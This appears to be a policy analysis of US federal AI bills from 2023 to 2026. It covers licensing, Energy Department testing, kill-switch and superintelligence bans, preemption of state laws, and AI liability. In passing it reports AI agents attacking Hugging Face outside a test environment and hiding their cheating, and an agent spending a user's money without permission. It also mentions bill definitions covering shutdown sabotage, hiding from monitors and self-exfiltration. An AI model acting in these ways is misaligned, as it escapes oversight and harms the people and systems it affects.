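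On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, saw no need for a new agency and wanted existing regulators to govern particular uses of AI. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

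That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. Companies would need a licence from an independent oversight body to develop sophisticated general-purpose models like GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents, and the body could audit applicants. The framework did not specify what made a model sophisticated enough to need a licence, or what test result would cause a company to lose its licence.

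The subcommittee held a hearing on the subject on 12 September, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licensing there. Neither senator then turned the scheme into a bill.

### Romney's review office

In April 2024 four senators, led by the Utah Republican Mitt Romney, published a narrower framework that covered only models that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. Developers would need a licence before releasing such a model. Licences would come in tiers, which might allow open publication of a low-risk model but limit a riskier one to vetted customers. The senators did not choose a regulator but listed four options: a coordinating body drawn from several agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency.

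By December the senators had chosen the Commerce Department as the regulator. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its five sponsors were Republicans Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King. The office would have borrowed staff from eight other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the agency that maintains U.S. nuclear weapons. This partly addresses Blumenthal's concern about expertise.

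The review would have worked as follows:

1. The office designs an evaluation and sets a baseline, meaning what a person could do towards building a weapon or mounting a cyberattack without the model.
2. The developer runs the evaluation before release and sends in the results.
3. The office may open a review, in which it scores the results against a standard rubric and decides whether the developer has done enough to reduce the risk. It has 90 days.
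4. If the remaining risk to national security is too high, the office may prohibit the release. It must explain why, and the developer can ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary.

This was a release gate run by a federal official, whereas SB 1047 had left the first judgement to the developer. It was weaker than the licence in the April framework because a model could be released unless the office acted to stop it. The bill's best idea was the baseline, which meant the office would have had no reason to stop a model that only repeated what any library holds. The bill also barred the office from requiring tests for any other kind of risk. It covered only models that left the developer's custody, so it would not have applied to a model that misbehaved inside a laboratory.

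The sponsors introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended 15 days later. Romney retired from the Senate the same day.

### The Energy Department's testing programme

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, which would make participation in federal testing a condition of release. The Energy Department, whose national laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons, would have 90 days to set up the programme. It would run classified tests, including attacks by red teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals, and give each developer a report on the risks it found. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request.

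The tests would look for "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, use by a foreign adversary, threats to infrastructure and "scheming behavior", in which a model deceives the people in charge of it. The bill's list also includes serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets, and it is not obvious how a laboratory test could measure these.

The US Senate bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day with no maximum, so a company that ignored the law for a year would owe at least $365 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The Senate bill also forbids release by anyone not participating in the programme and, apparently because of a drafting error, gives no later start date for that rule. Taken literally, this means no company could release a covered model until the department had a programme to join.

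Hawley and Blumenthal had dropped the licence requirement, but their bill left open the possibility of licensing later. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including "licensing requirements" based on the test results. The Secretary would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, up to nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The plan to test first and set licensing criteria afterwards resembles the approach of Newsom's expert group in California, though the Energy Department would have had much more power to collect evidence.

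Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate, but calls its mix of compulsory disclosure and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme". It also notes that the bill provides no new money. Blumenthal's 2023 warning therefore applies to his own bill, unless the department could pay for the work from its existing budget.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no later action as of June 2026. A broader draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes an Energy Department programme with the same name, according to a summary from her office.

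### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before the Hugging Face breach became public, so they did not write it in response to the breach.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering them to others. Such a company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security.

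After such an incident, the Homeland Security Secretary could order the company to slow, suspend or shut down the model, in proportion to the danger. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would count as denied, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

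The bill defines an incident far more broadly than SB 53 does. An unintended act by a model counts if it kills ten people or causes $100 million of damage. Even without causing harm, a model triggers the definition if it sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal nobody gave it. The last category could include a good deal of ordinary chatbot misbehaviour, so its reach would depend heavily on the Secretary's restraint.

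The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could have invoked that exclusion after its agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The government would answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. A later version would need to settle whether the exclusion still applies in such cases, a question that has also arisen under the EU AI Act.

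This power takes effect only once something has gone wrong, so unlike a licence, it does not depend on anyone predicting which models are dangerous. It can do little about a model whose weights are already on other people's computers. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Secretary a similar emergency power.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, tried to slow the AI industry with a bill to halt new data centres. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the U.S. Senate (2026), and stayed there. On 3 September, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. They introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

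The sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence between the summary of 3 September and the bill's introduction, which explains why press accounts differ. The summary, which reuses much of the wording of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The definition in the release at introduction, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human abilities across most domains. A model that equals a skilled professional in many fields would have met the September definition but probably not the bill's.

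A system also counts as superintelligence, and so falls under the ban, if it is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, whatever its general abilities. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition is much narrower because a system must combine long-term autonomy, human-level ability in most domains, and the potential to change itself in ways that escape control.

The Sanders superintelligence ban would immediately pause work on advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The EU uses the same threshold for systemic risk, but there it triggers only a duty to evaluate. GPT-4 had already exceeded this threshold, so the pause would affect every leading developer.

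The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend heavily on the president, who would nominate the department's head and could shorten the pause by filling posts quickly and approving lenient rules. The Senate could prolong it by refusing to confirm nominees.

After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The proposal adds a ban to the licensing scheme Altman asked for in 2023.

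Casar also described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch. If deceiving humans were enough for a ban, at least one existing model would already qualify, because OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their cheating in July.

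People who break or evade the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer speaking in a personal capacity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants stronger safeguards, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". President Trump had told the United Nations the day before, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

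### How far each proposal got

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who would decide | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing framework, September 2023 | Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | New independent body | Published, with a hearing; never a bill |
| Review office, April and December 2024 | Romney (R), Reed (D), Jerry Moran (R), King (I) | Commerce Department | Introduced and sent to committee; lapsed January 2025 |
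| Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department | Sent to committee |
| Data centre moratorium, March 2026 | Sanders (I) | Congress, by passing safeguards | Sent to committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Homeland Security Department | Introduced |
| Ban on superintelligence, September 2026 | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | New Department of AI | Sent to committee |

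The public record shows no committee vote on any of the five bills. The U.S. House of Representatives lists only one version of the AI Kill Switch Act, the one introduced in July as H.R. 9917. Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, after the November elections, that both versions of the Sanders-Casar bill were still in committee. All four bills of the present Congress will lapse when it ends in January unless they pass first.

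### Why none of them reached a vote

Republican control of the committees is a good explanation for the delay in 2025 and 2026. Ted Cruz of Texas has chaired the Senate Commerce Committee since January 2025. In the same month that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill, Cruz introduced one that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. Hawley and Blumenthal could hold hearings in their own Judiciary subcommittee, but neither sat on Cruz's committee, and they could not put their bill on its agenda. In the House, a bipartisan group of ten members asked the leadership in September 2026 to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. This suggests that the delay was not entirely a matter of party.

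It does not explain 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. In July 2024 the Commerce Committee approved a bill for the federal AI Safety Institute to develop voluntary standards. Romney had not yet introduced his proposal for a review office. Supporters of federal approval spent those two years, their most favourable period, publishing frameworks.

The effect of company opposition is harder to test, because no proposal came close enough to a vote that companies needed to defeat it. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft were asking for licences, and Congress still did not write a licensing bill. By May 2025 Altman had changed his position, telling Cruz's committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". His reversal may have made it easier for Republicans to ignore the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but they had their own reasons. Casar says some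 people in the industry object to one country pausing without an international agreement, but many members of Congress share that objection without any prompting from companies.

**The choice of agency** has changed with almost every proposal. Blumenthal and Hawley switched from a new independent body to the Energy Department in two years. The choice matters because it affects which committee gets the bill, and so which chair can block it. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that members have not agreed whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. Still, the disagreement seems to be more a symptom than a cause of Congress's failure to pass a law. Romney's group narrowed four options to one in eight months, and a committee that wanted a law could do the same.

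The lack of agreed criteria is a more serious problem. Each proposal for approval before release leaves the agency to decide what tests a model must pass. Congress often delegates this way. Drug regulators decide for themselves what evidence shows that a medicine is safe, but they can rely on clinical trials, whereas testers of AI models still disagree about what a failed test means. Romney's baseline was the most developed answer, but it did not specify the test and would have given the office a year to design one.

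The gap is the biggest problem for the superintelligence ban, because it carries prison sentences. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. Before training a model, an engineer would need to know whether it would exceed human performance in "most domains", and there is no accepted list of domains. The threshold of 10^25 operations is much easier to obey, since a company can calculate in advance how many operations it will use. If the bill were challenged in court, the pause would probably have a better chance of surviving than the permanent ban.

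President Trump is another obstacle. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, which Republicans can cite as an alternative to mandatory review. Democrats will be able to hold votes when they take over the committees in January 2027, but the Senate's 60-vote rule and Trump's veto will remain. In early December, the Associated Press found that the leading ideas in Congress were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency rules, but not licensing.

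## Federal bills to override state AI laws

Republicans in Congress and the White House have put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI than into federal safety rules. The Senate rejected their first attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, by 99 votes to 1. The most serious attempt since then, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the states' frontier safety rules with stricter federal versions.

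### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill 215 to 214, almost entirely along party lines. *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws*, a press report, notes that the first draft of the moratorium on state AI laws was quietly added to the House bill. It included no federal AI rules to replace the state ones. More than 30 California legislators from both parties wrote to House leaders to object, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025).

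The Senate handled the bill under reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is meant for provisions that affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states regulating AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the text still put $42 billion of broadband grants at risk. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans also worried about the grants, so the unclear drafting probably lost Cruz votes whichever reading was right.

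Other Republicans thought their own states had good AI laws. According to Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, the opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, objected that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* reports that she and Cruz then agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, according to IAPP.

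Blackburn abandoned the deal on the night of 30 June and joined Cantwell in proposing to strip the provision. The next day, only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Opposition was narrower than the vote suggests, because even Cruz voted to remove his own measure once it was lost. Republicans held 53 seats and could lose only three votes, so public opposition from Blackburn, Susan Collins, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul was enough to defeat the moratorium.

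The House voted on the moratorium as part of the whole budget, so a Republican who disliked it would have had to defeat the president's main bill to stop it. In the Senate, an amendment let members vote on the moratorium separately. Republicans later dropped another block on state AI laws from the annual defence bill, according to the press report *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

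### Lawsuits, grants and a policy statement

The president cannot repeal a state law, so the administration tried to discourage states from keeping their AI laws. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

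On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Courts apply implied preemption when state and federal law clash and Congress has not said which should prevail. But Congress has passed no general AI law for a state law to conflict with, and EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

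Colorado had already weakened its 2024 act, which regulated AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were not the only pressure, since Polis had voiced doubts about the original act when he signed it. But Colorado's replacement and the stalling of a frontier AI bill in Utah after a White House letter suggest that the administration can weaken or stall state AI legislation without winning a case, although New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs.

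### The Great American AI Act

According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the announcement of Mythos had moved her to act. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, is dated 4 June 2026. Its first part would set national rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers for developers of frontier models. It would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use AI.

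In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan wrote, "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." The draft went beyond the state laws by allowing penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, compared with state caps of $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Progressives in Trahan's state also objected (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). Texas Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the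 freeze in court.

Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating a separate package with senators. Blackburn's office told Axios that the package included child-safety rules, protection for creators and age verification, and denied that it was "blanket pre-emption". Axios concluded that the Obernolte-Trahan proposal was unlikely to be the basis for AI policy in that Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act's duties

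The two sponsors reworked the frontier provisions over seven weeks and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more members from each party. The bill applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and sorts them by revenue and by spending on AI development.

| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
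| Frontier | No minimum beyond the compute threshold | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

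The spending test covers companies that invest heavily before they earn much. But each level also has a minimum revenue, so a laboratory that spent several billion dollars and sold almost nothing would have only the lightest duties.

Unlike SB 53, the bill provides for minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set them. A company that broke the rules could owe $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the companies' reports and sue under the federal law.

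**Verifiers.** The yearly auditor checks whether a large developer follows its framework. For a very large developer, an independent verification organisation must also judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. Illinois does not require its auditors to make this judgement. To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed methods to the Commerce Department. It then gets access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier sends its reports to the company and the government at the same time, and the company has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommended corrections.

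A verifier could lose its licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Victims of a disaster could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The risk of losing its licence would give a verifier a reason to be strict, although developers would still choose their own verifiers, as in Illinois.

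The standard they apply is also loose. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. If this test is simple arithmetic, a model expected to bring $20 billion of benefits would pass even with a one in ten chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a verifier's recommendations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves the first decision on releasing a dangerous model to the company that profits from it.

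The bill would require developers to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having reason to believe it had happened. If lives were in immediate danger, they would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The bill's definition of an incident is wider than California's because it includes theft of a model's weights or loss of control even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, although the text does not define loss of control.

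### Emergency orders

If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral. The process would run as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order suspending or restricting a model, including the developer's own use of it. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate.
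2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The burden of justifying the order is on the Secretary.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and renew that only on a new finding that the danger persists.
4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

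Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so deliberately could face up to ten years in prison. An order normally also covers modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not escape it by fine-tuning.

The section would also limit the government, because no federal official, including the president, could use any other power to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. Developers have a reason to want this, since the government would have to go through a hearing and a court instead of improvising with older powers.

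The bill sets a high threshold for an order, using the same casualty and damage figures for catastrophic risk as SB 53. A model that repeatedly broke into other companies' computers might not meet it.

### A ceiling or a floor

Section 9(b) forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI, and their laws protecting children. They could apparently keep whistleblower protections too, since the bill does not mention them.

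The bill as introduced is narrower than the June draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office had named AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, among the laws the draft would override. The introduced bill covers disclosures about training only when they relate to catastrophic risk, so it would probably leave AB 2013 in force.

In a lawsuit, a state could argue that a law already in force imposes no "new" obligation. The ban on enforcing such laws suggests otherwise, as does the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which says the clause is aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act.

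Section 9(b) of the federal bill works as a ceiling, so Illinois could not enforce its stricter audit rule. Suppose a company has trained a model above the compute threshold, earns $600 million a year, and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years. From 2028, Illinois would require it to hire an auditor every year because its revenue exceeds $500 million. The federal bill would not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion. With Illinois's rule blocked, the company would not have to be audited. If section 9(b) were a floor, Illinois could still require the audit because its rule is stricter.

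Both laws would require an audit of a company that had spent $2 billion, so they would be harder to compare. The federal penalty is much larger, but the Illinois law might be stricter on some details. If the federal law were a floor, someone would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause, and companies and states would probably fight over that in court.

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, section 9(b) would apply at once, but large developers would have until January 2028 to publish their frameworks. California would therefore lose its framework rule, which is already in force, a year before the federal one applied. Assessments by verifiers would start a year after the department licensed the first verifier, probably not before mid-2028. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay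 in force until their replacements were ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the bill drops the June draft's three-year limit, so the ban would be permanent.

### Where the bill stands

Trahan's office quoted supporters of the bill in *What They're Saying*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". Nathan Calvin of Encode found it meaningfully better than the June draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, also supported the bill.

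Obernolte and Trahan had split their package into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The bills on research and technology cleared the House Science Committee in July. The House sent the FRONTIER Act mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. On 17 September Obernolte said that he hoped for a hearing there in November and that the bills could be recombined for a full House vote in December.

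The White House turned to a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These resemble some of the FRONTIER Act's duties, but the accord has no legal force.

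After Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill on 19 November. This version would let state laws stand if they were more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

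Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. Obernolte's office had announced the bill in July as a national framework. For him, the bill would lose most of its purpose if it only set a floor, because companies would have to obey both the federal law and every stricter state law.

### One national rule or many

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, supports a single national rule on economic grounds. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

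At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave more practical reasons for overriding state AI laws (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said that some state laws require websites to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do it. He also said that states may define AI products differently, and that small firms might withdraw from states where compliance costs too much.

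These problems are real for a company offering an app in 50 states. They are much less serious under frontier safety rules, which exempt small firms from most duties. The California, New York and Illinois laws are also very similar, so a developer could probably use most of one framework in all three states. The industry would have a better argument if its main concern were that future state laws will be less alike.

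Doug Fiefia, the Republican sponsor of Utah's bill, replied that states had acted because Congress had not. He called them "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments could guide federal law, and objected to a three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." That objection applies even more to the bill as introduced, which has no end date. But Fiefia accepted that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, the subject of the FRONTIER Act. He wanted states to keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and section 9 leaves them most of it.

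Butler, on the same panel, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then resolve direct conflicts under ordinary preemption doctrine, without a clause like section 9(b).

### Does preemption help safety duties pass?

Preemption helped get the bill written. Obernolte wanted a national rule, Trahan wanted binding safety duties, and neither was likely to get a bipartisan bill without accepting the other's demand. The resulting bill was stricter than anything the states had enacted. The moratorium had offered no federal duties in return for preemption, and it failed even though Republicans controlled both houses.

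There is less evidence that preemption helps a bill to advance. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill does not pair its requirements with preemption, and it has stayed in committee. The FRONTIER Act also stalled in committee, while the research bills from the same package cleared theirs. The research bills were easier to support because they imposed no duties on frontier developers, so it is unclear whether preemption or regulation itself held the FRONTIER Act back.

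The sponsors now disagree over this clause. Under a ceiling, Democrats would give up laws that already exist in three states for federal duties that would take a year or more to start and would be enforced at first by an administration that has opposed strict regulation. The state laws remain if no bill passes, so Democrats can wait. A floor would remove that objection but give companies little relief. Democrats will also still be four votes short of the 60 they need in the Senate, and Trump could veto the bill.

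More state laws would give companies more reason to accept strict federal duties in exchange for a single national rule, but would also give Democrats more to lose by agreeing to one. A compromise might keep the ceiling but delay it until the federal duties took effect. That would meet the research institute's objection without leaving companies under two sets of rules indefinitely. None of the three speakers at the December debate was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

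## Liability bills in Congress, the states and the European Union

Under the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, only the state can sue a developer that breaks its safety duties. A person injured by a model has to sue under ordinary law. Some legislators have tried to make these lawsuits easier to win, while others have tried to protect developers from them.

### What an injured person must prove

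Keith (2026), in *Panel*, explains that a negligence claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. In a product liability claim, the claimant must show that the product was defective or lacked adequate warnings. This route is available only if AI counts as a product, which is still in dispute.

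Fault and defect are hard to prove because developers train a model instead of programming its behaviour line by line, so there may be no faulty instruction. The field also has no settled standard for adequate testing, and the company holds its test records.

Causation is difficult to establish because many parties can contribute to one accident. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) lists four for an AI agent, each of which can blame the others: the developer of the model, the vendor that packaged it, the business that gave it access to its systems, and the employee who set it to work. The panellists in Keith's report thought claims would be even harder if a user had deliberately told the agent to do wrong, or if several people had modified an open-source model.

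Damage is the easiest element to prove when someone is physically hurt. But American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and many losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) mentions a report that OpenAI's agent Operator spent a user's money without permission. A catastrophe, by contrast, could cause more damage than the company could pay for. The panel discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to buy insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, and caps their liability in return.

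Computer crime law has a further gap. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim who has lost at least $5,000 sue a hacker, but it generally requires intent, so a company that didn't know its agent was breaking into someone's servers can argue that it had none.

### Bills that would widen liability

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. It would have stopped companies from using Section 230, the liability shield for websites, as a defence against claims about what their generative AI produces. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, had already said that it did not protect such output, so the bill would mainly have spared claimants from having to argue the point. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block, and Ted Cruz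 objected.

Hawley's next liability bill, with the Democrat Dick Durbin, went much further. U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let people sue a developer in federal court on any of four grounds:

- The developer designed the system carelessly.
- It was careless about instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. In this case the developer is liable even if it took every possible care.

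The bill would also make some of these claims easier to prove. A claimant alleging careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, but not if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily result from defects. A system that broke an applicable safety rule would count as defective, but a company that followed the rules could still be held liable. The definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer would struggle to argue that a dangerous ability was not part of the system's design.

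Unlike the frontier laws, the AI LEAD Act has no compute or revenue threshold. It would cover almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, presumably including spam filters. It would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. One large AI provider now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright.

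The bill seems not to let businesses sue, although its headings refer to harm to businesses. The list of those who may sue contains only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals, so Hugging Face probably could not have sued OpenAI in its own name. Another clause would apply the bill to harm that happened before it became law, which the National Law Review warns could raise due process and fairness objections.

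Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft contains very similar rules and would also repeal Section 230 after two years. She had not introduced it when the law firm Barnes & Thornburg described it later that month in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

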